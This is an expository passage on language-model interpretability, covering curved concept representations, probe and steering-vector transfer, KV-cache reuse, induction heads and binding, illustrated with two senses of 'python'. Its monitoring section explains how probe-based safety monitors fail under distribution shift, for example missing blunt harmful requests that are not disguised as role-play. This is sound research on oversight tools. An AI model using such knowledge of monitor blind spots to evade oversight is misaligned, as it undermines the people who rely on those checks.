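Some concepts may have no single direction. If the days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle, a direction pointing at Monday would give a score of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. This direction would pick out Monday fairly well, but no direction in the circle's plane would give all seven days a high score. Describing how the days relate to each other would require the whole plane.

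Bhalla and colleagues found arrangements like this in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface with hues running around it. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the model uses these shapes.

Autoencoders captured the shapes only in pieces. When the concept was years, most autoencoders learned some features that activated for years with a particular last digit and others that activated for a particular decade. Bhalla and colleagues think this piecemeal coverage explains some of the instability between runs, since many different sets of short straight pieces can cover a curve equally well. It may also explain why strengthening one feature often has little effect or unwanted effects, because doing so pushes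 the activation off the curve.

None of this rules out a global concept, because the same curve could be present in every prompt. But Bhalla and colleagues found the curves using template sentences in which little changed except the day or the colour. As with a direction, researchers still need to test whether a curve found this way also appears in other kinds of text.

### What happens over the course of a text

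Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, object to a different assumption. The loss of a sparse autoencoder is a sum over tokens, and each token's penalty depends only on the features at that token. In terms of probability, minimizing such a sum is like assuming that

P(features at all tokens) = P(features at token 1) × P(features at token 2) × …

That is the formula for independent events. It implies that the features at one token provide no information about those at the next, and that the typical number of active features doesn't change as the text goes on.

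Actual activations fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that activations at later positions varied in more dimensions than those at earlier ones. They also found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80 percent of the variance at the next token, whereas 500 random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would explain only about 12 percent.

They therefore split each activation into a part that one can predict from earlier tokens and a new part:

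activation at token t = predictable part + new part

A small attention layer produces the predictable part of each token's vector, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder handles the rest. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, tokens from the same event in a story had similar predictable parts, while the features of standard autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the standard features matched the misleading one. In chats, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's.

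This evidence is a reason to trust standard features less as a guide to context, but it doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis. Lubana and colleagues still use one fixed list of directions for both parts. Standard autoencoders rebuilt the activations about as accurately as the new method did, so they kept the information about context but spread it over features in a form that is hard to read. A "Python" feature from a standard autoencoder may therefore track the word well but be a poor indicator of whether the conversation as a whole concerns programming.

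Later work supports the point about time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features from earlier tokens helped reconstruct later activations only when they came from the same document. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains some features to represent information that lasts over a text and others to represent details of the current token.

### Do probes work on other prompts?

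A probe avoids the problem of how to divide the space, because the researcher chooses the concept in advance. The usual kind computes

P(concept present) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples sets the direction w and the number b. An even simpler method uses the difference in means, subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Either way, the result depends on the examples, and several studies have tested whether it works on others.

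Many of them concern truth. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a dataset of made-up answers. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across eight models, the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested on HaluEval scored 0.99, so the activations did contain the information needed to tell its correct and incorrect answers apart. The directions from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of only 0.08.

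*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that truth probes generally failed on new tasks and transferred only when the probe directions for the two tasks were aligned. The title slightly overstates this, because the paper counts any cosine below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, and 0.4 is far higher than random directions would give.

Even the instructions in a prompt can change the direction that a probe finds for truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), adding a request to judge correctness made the probes for some factual tasks almost orthogonal to those trained without it. The probes for arithmetic changed less.

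A probe trained on one kind of prompt sometimes works on another. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on questions about real things, then tested it on questions about made-up ones. At layer 24, the probe scored 0.84 and 0.91 on two types of question, where chance was 0.5, but it was near chance up to layer 16. A researcher who tested only the earlier layers would have concluded that the model had no common direction.

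### Why does a direction fail to transfer?

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, give two reasons. A probe may have learned something that merely accompanied the concept in its training examples, or the model may really represent the concept differently in different contexts. Their method, CARE, allows for both by splitting the direction for each context:

direction in context z = shared direction + correction for z

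The correction is at a right angle to the shared direction, and training fits the two together.

One experiment by Karlekar and colleagues shows the first problem clearly. They trained probes to tell singular subjects from plural ones. In the training data, 95 percent of the singular subjects were simple ("The boy") and 95 percent of the plural ones had an extra clause ("The boys that the father visits"). They weakened or reversed this link in the test sentences. The table compares the probes' accuracy in layer 10 of GPT-2 with what a probe would score if it detected only the extra clause.

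| Link between number and clause | Clause only | Difference in means | Ordinary trained probe | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| None | 50% | 50.0% | 56.6% | 90.9% |
| Reversed | 5% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 84.5% |

The difference-in-means direction behaves almost exactly like a detector for extra clauses. Someone who tested it only on sentences like those in training would have mistaken it for the model's concept of plural.

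A probe for "python" could go wrong in the same way. If the positive examples came from a programming forum and the negative ones from a pet forum, the probe could score perfectly by detecting code of any kind. To prevent this, the negative examples would also have to include texts about JavaScript.

Training on several contexts usually improves results on contexts left out of training. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets instead of one raised Mistral-7B's score by 42 and 33 points on two held-out datasets, but raised the scores of GPT-2 models by at most 5.2 points. When Karlekar and colleagues tested toxicity probes on social groups absent from training, CARE's shared direction was the most accurate probe for 11 of 15 combinations of model and group.

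For each layer, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how a small change in an activation affects the probability of each token, now or later in the text, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. The averaging is meant to remove whatever is specific to one prompt. This produces one direction for every token in the vocabulary without using any labels, including one for " python" if the tokenizer keeps it whole. But that direction represents a tendency to say the word, so it would cover both the snake and the programming language.

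### Steering with a vector from other prompts

Steering vectors have similar problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which the vectors often worked poorly on new kinds of prompts or after small changes of wording. Even on familiar prompts, their effect varied widely, and some outputs moved in the wrong direction.

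But a direction that fails as a probe may still steer well. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the difference in means identified only 6 percent of subjects correctly when Karlekar and colleagues reversed the link with the extra clause. Yet when they used it to change the subject's grammatical number, the opposite verb became more than five times as likely as the original one. No other method in that test steered as well. The vector probably contains both the plural and the extra clause. A probe adds up the evidence from both, and the clause can outweigh the plural, whereas the choice between "is" and "are" depends mostly on the plural. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) similarly finds that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for steering it.

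Successful steering is weak evidence that two contexts share a direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) made vectors from several datasets, intended to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. A vector's effect depended mainly on the dataset it was applied to, and much less on the one it came from. In Gemma 3 12B, one vector worked on other datasets although it did not align with the vectors made from them. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect.

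### What failed transfer means for monitoring

Probes take little compute to run, so developers could use them to watch for unwanted concepts while a model is working. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for this purpose for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. To avoid accidental clues, they generated the training texts in pairs with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. They then applied the probes to each word of longer stories. In an example from Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's score rose above 0.5 when the words implied ambition and fell again afterwards. Going from a few sentences to a 32-sentence story is a real change of context, but a language model wrote both kinds of text, and conversations with real users could differ more.

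In Karlekar and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests, nearly all the harmful requests in training used role-play or other disguises, and nearly all the harmless ones were direct. On similar requests, the difference in means was 95 percent accurate in Qwen2.5-7B. When most of the harmful requests were direct and most of the harmless ones were disguised, accuracy fell to 24 percent. A monitor using the difference in means would miss blunt requests for dangerous help and flag harmless fiction, and testing it on more data like the training set would not reveal the problem. CARE's shared direction did better but reached only 45 percent in the same layer.

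On a sample of prompts from WildGuard, a separate collection, the shared direction was 79.7 percent accurate in Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5 percent for the best competing method. Half the prompts in the sample were harmful and half were safe, and the shared direction still misclassified about one in five.

A low probe score may mean that the concept is absent, or that the model represents it along a direction the probe doesn't measure. Developers can't tell which from the score alone, so they need to test the probe on labelled examples of the kind of text the model will process, and test it again when that text changes.

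## What changes when both prompts are placed in one context?

Suppose someone types both example prompts into one message: "My pet python sheds its skin. My python script crashed." The model processes both occurrences of "python" in a single run, so attention can move information from the earlier occurrence to the later one. The causal mask prevents information from moving in the other direction.

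### What each "python" can draw on

The first "python" keeps the activations it had when the snake sentence stood alone. One can show this layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vectors at "My", " pet" and " python" come from the same rows of the embedding table in both runs. Now suppose the vectors at these three positions still match after layer n. The next layer multiplies them by the same matrices, so the queries, keys and values match too. The causal mask limits the sum at " python" to these three positions, and the feedforward block uses only the result. The vectors therefore also match after layer n + 1, and so on to the last layer. In short,

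activation at position i = a function of tokens 1 to i only

The second "python" has much more to draw on than it had alone. If the two sentences change places, so do the roles.

| Order | Text before the first "python" | Text before the second "python" |
|---|---|---|
| Snake sentence first | "My pet" | the whole snake sentence, then "My" |
| Script sentence first | "My" | the whole script sentence, then "My pet" |

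When the snake sentence comes first, all the informative context before the second "python" is about a snake, because "script" comes later. The vector at that "python" may well lean towards the snake, although it probably leaned towards programming when its sentence was the whole prompt. The model can correct the mistake from " script" onwards, but the vector at " python" does not change.

Companies that run language models rely on the first half of this argument to save computation. When two requests begin with the same tokens, their software reuses the stored keys and values for that opening. *SARP* (2026) cites a finding that stored keys and values could be reused for 95.7 percent of input tokens in recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

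The match is exact only in ideal arithmetic. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), as *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) points out, and software does not always add the numbers in the same order. The small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same 200 texts both token by token and all at once. With 16-bit numbers, the continuations differed in 166 cases, though accuracy differed by only about one percentage point. With 32-bit numbers, they never differed. These rounding differences do not carry any information about the crashed script back to the first "python".

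BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. Joining the sentences can therefore change the representation of both occurrences of "python", whichever sentence comes first.

### What the mask costs

Decoder-only and BERT-style models respond differently to the order of a prompt. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5 percent when it came after them. For BERT-style models, the order made almost no difference.

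When the passage came last, the decoder-only models were about as accurate as they were with no passage. The last token could still draw on both the passage and the options, but the model had computed the options' activations without the passage. Ok and Lee replaced those activations with ones from a run in which the passage came first, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, because the second copy could draw on the passage.

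*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) uses the same trick to get better vectors from decoder-only models. It puts a sentence into the prompt twice and keeps only the activations from the second copy. In a single copy of "My python script crashed", "script" comes too late to affect the activations at "python". With two copies, the second "python" could draw on the "script" in the first.

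When a model processes a text without the text before it, the resulting activations evidently lack something the model needs to relate the two. In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) had five models process pieces of text separately, then joined the stored keys and values and asked questions about the texts. On their scale, 0 is the score without the texts and 1 is the score when the model processes everything in order. After a correction for position, the joined pieces scored 0.63 and 0.55 on two sets of questions about single documents, but only 0.21 on questions that required combining several articles.

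### How far can an earlier mention pull a later one?

To see the pull more clearly, let the second sentence be "The script I wrote in python crashed", so that its clue comes before the word. Suppose each "python" has a code score, positive for programming and negative for the snake. At some layer, the earlier occurrence stands at −2 and the later one at +2. An attention head at the later occurrence gives weight 0.25 to the earlier one and 0.75 to itself. If the head passes the scores on unchanged, the mixture is

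0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = +1

The later "python" still counts as programming, but less clearly than before. (A real head adds its output to the vector that is already there. That would give 2 + 1 = 3, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 if the head had put all its weight on the later occurrence.)

If earlier mentions of the snake get a total weight of w, the mixture is 2 − 4w, so it changes sign only when w is more than 0.5. One mention may not get that much weight, but several together might. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) found that as a word occurs more often, causal models give less attention to each copy but more to all the copies combined. Ten mentions of the snake with a weight of 0.06 each would total 0.6 and bring the mixture to −0.4. However, more copies do not always affect the output more strongly. When Wang asked models to fill a gap in a new sentence, extra copies of a word first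 made that word more likely and then less likely.

The attention weights also depend on how well the heads pick out relevant clues. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière, 2025) found heads in two small decoder-only models whose attention to clue words rose and fell during training with the models' ability to tell word senses apart. Disabling these heads reduced that ability, particularly in the smaller model. A head that puts most of its weight on "script" has little left for the earlier "python".

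### Joining two sentences in BERT

Coenen and colleagues tested the effect on real sentences in 2019. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as their two sentences with "went". They again represented each sense by its average vector, taken over all its occurrences, and computed

similarity ratio = cos(h, average for the correct sense) / cos(h, average for the other sense)

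where h is the word's activation in one sentence. A ratio below 1 means that the word lies closer to the wrong sense, which they counted as a misclassification. They measured the ratio for each sentence alone, then joined the two sentences with "and" and measured it again.

The ratio fell in every layer. The table gives the last layer's results for the full vectors and for vectors compressed by the matrix trained to bring out differences in sense.

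| | Sentence alone | Joined to the other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, full vectors | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Misclassified, full vectors | 2.43% | 8.23% |
| Average ratio, compressed vectors | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| Misclassified, compressed vectors | 2.27% | 7.31% |

Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratio, which rules out sentence length alone as the cause of the blurred sense. This result is also in some tension with the conclusion of Coenen and colleagues that tokens "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". Taken literally, that conclusion implies that a random sentence should have had some effect as well.

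The experiment leaves open which part of the other sentence caused the shift. That sentence contained the same word in another sense, along with other words related to that sense. In the python example, the snake sense might weaken because of the second "python" or because of "script" and "crashed". Testing a sentence such as "My program crashed" would separate the two explanations, because it is about programming but doesn't contain "python".

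The low error rate for single sentences is also partly due to the design. There were only two senses to choose from, and each sentence's own vector seems to have been included in the average for its sense. The comparison between joined and single sentences is more reliable than either error rate alone.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on a decoder-only model, though it would be easy to run. The representation of the word in the first sentence could not change, so any change would have to appear in the second sentence. Researchers could then check whether the word there changes more than it does in BERT.

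### Does the earlier sense affect later answers?

The closest evidence for chatbots comes from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023), which gave ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, a psychological test of what people do after reading an ambiguous word. The models first received a list of sentences. Some contained an ambiguous word, as in "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", and others used a synonym, as in "The man accepted the job in the accountancy firm". The models then had to name a word that they associated with "post", which can mean a job or the mail.

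| Share of answers that fit the primed sense | Same word earlier | Synonym earlier | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53% | 38% | 33% |
| Vicuna | 32% | 19% | 15% |

An earlier use of the same word had a large, statistically significant effect in both models, but an earlier synonym had no significant effect in either. This comparison, which the BERT experiment lacked, suggests that the earlier occurrence of the word matters more than the subject of the sentence around it. The test measures the models' answers, so it doesn't show where in the network the sense carried over.

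Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, repeated the test with 20 models and a large group of people. Llama-3.1-70B gave the primed meaning 52 percent of the time after the same word and 38 percent after a synonym. People did so 20 and 18 percent of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that the model still has the earlier sentence in its context, whereas a person has only a memory of it.

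The second "python" in "My pet python sheds its skin. My python script crashed" is much like the bare word "post", because nothing before it in its own sentence shows which sense the writer means. We should therefore expect the snake sense to carry over from the first sentence.

### How attention connects two mentions

Carrying a sense over requires a route from the later position to the earlier text. The best-known route uses induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before, and it needs help from another head in an earlier layer:

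1. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position. The vector at " sheds" then contains a record that " python" came just before it.
2. At the second " python", the induction head looks for positions with that record. It finds " sheds" and makes " sheds" more likely as the next token.

In the joined prompt, this prediction is wrong because the next token is " script". The head matched the two tokens without using their meaning. Induction heads work equally well on random strings, which have no meaning.

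A second kind of head copies whole words or names. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found such heads in four open decoder-only models and called them concept induction heads. They tested repeated words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They looked for heads whose output, at the token just before the word's second occurrence, raised the probability of "ax", which was still two tokens away. A head that does this probably carries the whole word. These heads generally attend to the last piece of a word, where models usually gather its meaning, while ordinary induction heads attend to the piece that comes next.

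Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head separately and tested whether the model could copy lists of words, translate them, and give synonyms and antonyms. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could no longer copy nonsense when the ordinary induction heads were disabled, though it could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. Either kind of head alone was enough for copying English words. Results in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

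When copying longer texts without 32 of their ordinary induction heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it, and Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into different Python code that does the same thing.

In our example, ordinary induction heads should connect the two uses of "python" because the tokens match. Concept heads should connect the snake sense with a later "snake", or with the snake's name in another language, and should be less likely to connect it with the script. These are still predictions, because Feucht and colleagues did not test ambiguous words.

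The later vector also needs to contain less when the model can attend to earlier text. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained inputs to small models so that the models would write out a name from the activation at its last token. The best accuracy without the original text was about 65 percent. For Phi-2, accuracy rose from 64 to 93 percent when the text containing the name was also in the context. The activation can work partly as a pointer, with attention retrieving the rest of the information from the earlier mention. Attention can't do this across separate prompts, because the earlier mention isn't in the context.

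### Keeping track of which python is which

A reader of the joined prompt knows that one python sheds its skin and that the other belongs to a script that crashed. Researchers call it binding when a model connects each entity with the facts stated about it. For example, given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model has to bind Ann to pie to answer "Who loves pie?"

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports three ways in which models retrieve the answer. The positional mechanism finds the clause by its place in the list, here the second. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, "pie", to find its partner. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. This pointer is useful because the causal mask prevents the vector at "Ann" in "Ann loves pie" from containing "pie", so searching for a name marked "pie" would fail. The later vector at "pie"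 can contain a pointer back to "Ann", which the model can follow.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the three mechanisms by copying the last token's activation from another prompt, chosen so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. Across nine models, the positional mechanism worked best at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20 clauses, it explained about 20 percent of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Combining all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 percent agreement.

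Position can be the same kind of information in every context, even when the contents differ completely. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists like "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and compared the last activation of the prompt when the question concerned Alice with the one when it concerned Bob. Averaged over many lists, the difference is a vector that roughly means "go from the first fact to the second". Zhou's hypothesis is that

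activation after the question ≈ part for this context + part for the fact's place in the list

where the second part is the same in every context.

Zhou tested this by adding such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and contents. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the intended other fact in 84 percent of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 36 percent. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. Copying the whole activation from another context worked in 81, 72 and 51 percent of cases, in the same order. After this copying, the models usually gave the fact at the corresponding place in their own list and rarely the answer from the other context.

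A model can represent "the second fact" in a way that works across prompts, while the content of that fact comes from only one prompt. When the two python prompts are joined and the model is asked about the script, it may find the second statement partly by its position in the text, without needing a general concept of Python at that step.

### Linking without merging

A model can link two mentions while keeping their meanings separate. In the example with scores, the later "python" dropped from +2 to +1 because the head added the snake's score to the entry that held the later mention's own score. The head could instead write the earlier score into a different entry. Suppose each vector has three entries: something common to all mentions of "python", the code score of the current mention, and the code score of an earlier one.

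- Alone, the later "python" is (3, 2, 0).
- After merging, it is (3, 1, 0).
- After linking, it is (3, 2, −2).

The linked vector contains more information than before, and the current python is still as clearly about code as it was.

The similarity ratio distinguishes merging from linking. If the average for programming is (3, 2, 0) and the average for the snake is (3, −2, 0), the ratio is 13/5 = 2.6 for the vector alone and 11/7 (about 1.57) after merging. It is still 2.6 after linking, because both averages have a zero in the third entry. The drop in the ratio that Coenen and colleagues measured therefore suggests some merging in BERT, though averages in a real model are less tidy.

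In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found evidence of linking in the decoder-only model Qwen3-32B. Their prompts described eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They trained probes to read the traits from activations at the ends of sentences. The probes could read both the current character's trait and the previous character's from the same activation, but along different directions. The weights of the two sets of probes had a correlation of only 0.11. The model seems to have separate places, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots, for "this character is brave" and "the previous character is brave".

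The model used the second slot only for some purposes. Changing the record of Alice in the next character's activations changed the model's answer when the question was who came after Alice, but had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall. For that question, the model relied on the activations at the tall character's own description. If the same is true of "python", the activations at a later "python" might contain a readable record that an earlier one was a snake, but the model might not use that record to answer a question about the snake.

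Holding two complete bindings at one token is harder. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one that reversed the roles for drinks. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at completing statements about who prepares what, and several larger models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. Most models had almost no trouble when each fact had its own sentence, as the two facts about pythons do.

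One part of a context can influence answers about another even when their bindings are separate. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" with and without the first sentence. In every model, including that sentence moved the answer closer in meaning to "koalas" more often than chance. In four of the nine, the influence was stronger when the sentences named different people than when they named the same person.

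The models could presumably have said who liked koalas, although Chen and colleagues did not ask. Similarly, a sentence about snakes might shift an answer about a Python script slightly towards snakes, even when the model clearly distinguishes the two meanings. The score measures only how often answers moved in the expected direction, not how far they moved. The shift may also be easier to detect with an open question about food than with a request to fix a script, which has few useful answers.

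### One sense per discourse

Human writers rarely use both senses of "python" in the same text. In 1992, William Gale, Kenneth Church and David Yarowsky reported that an ambiguous word nearly always keeps the same sense throughout a text, a pattern called "one sense per discourse". An article that mentions a python in a zoo will probably mean the snake whenever it uses the word. The rule is less reliable for closely related senses, such as a newspaper as a company and as a sheet of paper, but the snake and the programming language are not closely related.

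This regularity makes text easier to predict. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that after a document mentions the snake once, 95 percent of its later uses of "python" also refer to the snake. A head that carries the sense forward from the earlier mention would improve the predictions in most documents, so training should favour it.

The next word can still reverse those odds. If " script" is 1,000 times as likely after the programming language as after the snake, the odds become 19 to 1,000, and the probability of the snake falls to about 2 percent. A model that leans towards the snake at "python" and switches to programming at " script" is therefore using the evidence well at each point. Its initial lean looks like a failure only because the joined prompts break a pattern that most documents follow.

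This would explain why an earlier "post" affected ChatGPT's answers more than a synonym did, since the regularity concerns repeated uses of the same word. But the explanation is a conjecture. One could test it by training two small models, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents that join texts using a word in different senses. If models learn from their training texts to carry a word's sense forward, the second model should carry senses forward less.

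## Can a context change what a concept is related to?

An earlier mention of "python" can shift a later one towards the same sense. A context can also change what a word is related to without changing its sense. For example, a prompt might explain a card game in which a python beats a wolf and loses to a mouse. "Python" still means the snake, but within the game it is more closely related to the wolf and the mouse than to the boa.

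Whether the model still uses the same concept depends on what makes a concept the same. According to conceptual role semantics, a theory that the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, rather than from a connection to things in the world. If that is right, two prompts can share a concept even when its vectors in the two point in quite different directions, as long as the relations match. But a context that changes enough of the relations also changes the concept. (The theory does need the word "enough". Otherwise, the news that one python has escaped from a zoo would create a new concept.)

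### Comparing relations instead of vectors

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures how well the relations match:

1. In each context, compute the distance between the vectors for every pair of concepts.
2. Rank the pairs from closest to furthest apart.
3. Correlate the rankings from the two contexts.

Researchers need a vector for every concept in each context, so they often put different words into the same sentence, such as "My pet python" and "My pet boa". The table gives invented distances between three words in three contexts, with the rank of each pair in brackets.

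| Pair | Pet context | Zoo context | Code context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "python" and "boa" | 0.2 (1) | 0.3 (1) | 0.7 (2) |
| "python" and "laptop" | 0.8 (2) | 0.6 (2) | 0.3 (1) |
| "boa" and "laptop" | 0.9 (3) | 0.8 (3) | 0.9 (3) |

The usual correlation for rankings is Spearman's. For n pairs without ties it is

RSA = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The pairs have the same ranking in the pet and zoo contexts, so the score for those two contexts is 1. Between the pet and code contexts, two pairs differ by one rank each. The squared differences sum to 2, so the score is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Three words are too few for a real test, because two random rankings of three pairs match exactly one time in six. The seven days of the week give 21 pairs.

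As with the rotated map, the score could still be 1 even if the two vectors for "python" were at right angles. Researchers can also replace one of the contexts with a table of ideal distances, such as those between points on a ring, to check whether the vectors are arranged in that shape.

### Where the relations stay the same

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used RSA to compare contexts within one model, LLaMA3-70B. Each prompt listed some descriptions with the matching words, then gave a new description followed by an arrow. After "Earth's natural satellite", the model should answer "moon". The descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. For each object tested, the researchers saved the activation at the arrow in the next-to-last layer, then computed the similarities among all the objects. They repeated this while varying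 which examples the prompt contained and how many.

The relations between concepts depended little on the examples once the prompt contained enough of them. The RSA score comparing these relations with those in 120-example prompts was 0.800 with one example and 0.970 with 24. Accuracy at naming the objects rose from 80 to 89 percent over the same range. The researchers conclude that the model builds a "context-independent" structure of concepts.

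That structure held across a narrow range of contexts. Every prompt was a list of dictionary entries, and none gave the model a reason to relate the moon to different things than usual. In the test closest to a conflict, one example paired the description in question with a meaningless symbol. The model repeated the symbol when it had no other examples, but shifted to the right word as correct examples of other concepts were added. The activation at the arrow also reflects what the model has inferred from a description and is about to name, and the model may represent "moon" differently in the middle of a sentence. The researchers note that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

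Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) varied the context more in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They put the numbers from 1 to 9 into sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums, products and counting, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". They took the activation at the number from BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen models. To compare two kinds of sentence, they shifted, rotated and rescaled one set of nine number vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

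The concepts' vectors did change between tasks. In the Qwen model trained for mathematics, the main directions of variation in one task usually accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation in another. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that tasks share the relations between concepts but not the concepts' vectors. This is the best evidence that relations can stay the same when the context changes within one model, though it concerns only nine concepts with an unusually clear order.

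The match was weaker for sentences about odd and even numbers or about primes, where 3 shares a property with 7 but not with 4. The model still ordered the numbers by size, but it also separated odd from even along a direction almost exactly perpendicular to size. Relations between concepts therefore seem to stay the same across contexts where the same relations are relevant, and to change somewhat when different ones are.

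The same team's study of six model families is about a different kind of sharing. There, Hu and colleagues treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which its word appears. For 40 concepts, they collected 100 passages each from Wikipedia. They describe the effect of a context as a displacement:

displacement of a word = its vector in the context − its vector in a neutral prompt

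The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word, and the other prompts were about things like the concept's sensory properties or a typical situation. Across about 1,000 words, no single direction accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation in the displacements. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, although both correlations were modest.

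These patterns were similar across models. Hu and colleagues used only the similarities among displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how held-out words would move in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models. Their predictions were much better than those made with shuffled similarities. The relations among the words themselves also matched well for most pairs of models.

"Shared" here means that two models treat a word alike when they process the same prompt, not that one model keeps the word's relations the same across prompts. If a context completely rearranged those relations in the same way in every model, the score would be just as high. The paper suggests that concepts are stable because their relations stay consistent, but its main results support this only for comparisons between models.

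### Words on a grid

Testing whether a context can change how concepts are related requires a context that contradicts what the model learned in training. In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) created such contexts from 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", placed at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a long random walk on this grid, so each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the words, with no stated rule, and had to predict a valid next step.

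Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They then plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components, the directions along which the averages varied most. A grid appeared once the walk was long enough. In another experiment, the words formed a ring with "apple" and "orange" far apart. The two fruits were close together in layer 6 but nearly opposite each other on the ring by layer 26.

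The researchers measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum of |h_i − h_j|² over all pairs of words i and j that are neighbours on the grid

Each h is the average activation for one word. Suppose three words form a chain, apple–car–bird, and each vector is a single number. If apple is at 0, car at 5 and bird at 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If the context moves them to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1 + 1 = 2. (Low energy is informative only if the words remain distinct, because the energy would also be zero if they all had the same vector.) In the experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it.

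Weekdays behaved differently. Their vectors already form a ring in the usual order, and the new walk connected days that are not neighbours in the week. The usual ring stayed intact in the first two components, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order.

Principal component analysis helps explain this because it ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, regardless of what later layers use. If the usual ring has a radius of 3 and the new one a radius of 1, the usual ring accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, of the variation and comes first. Training had already spread the weekdays around a large ring, whereas "apple" and "sand" had no comparable prior order. So the usual weekday order remained the larger pattern in the vectors, even though it did not determine the answers.

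### Does the model use the grid?

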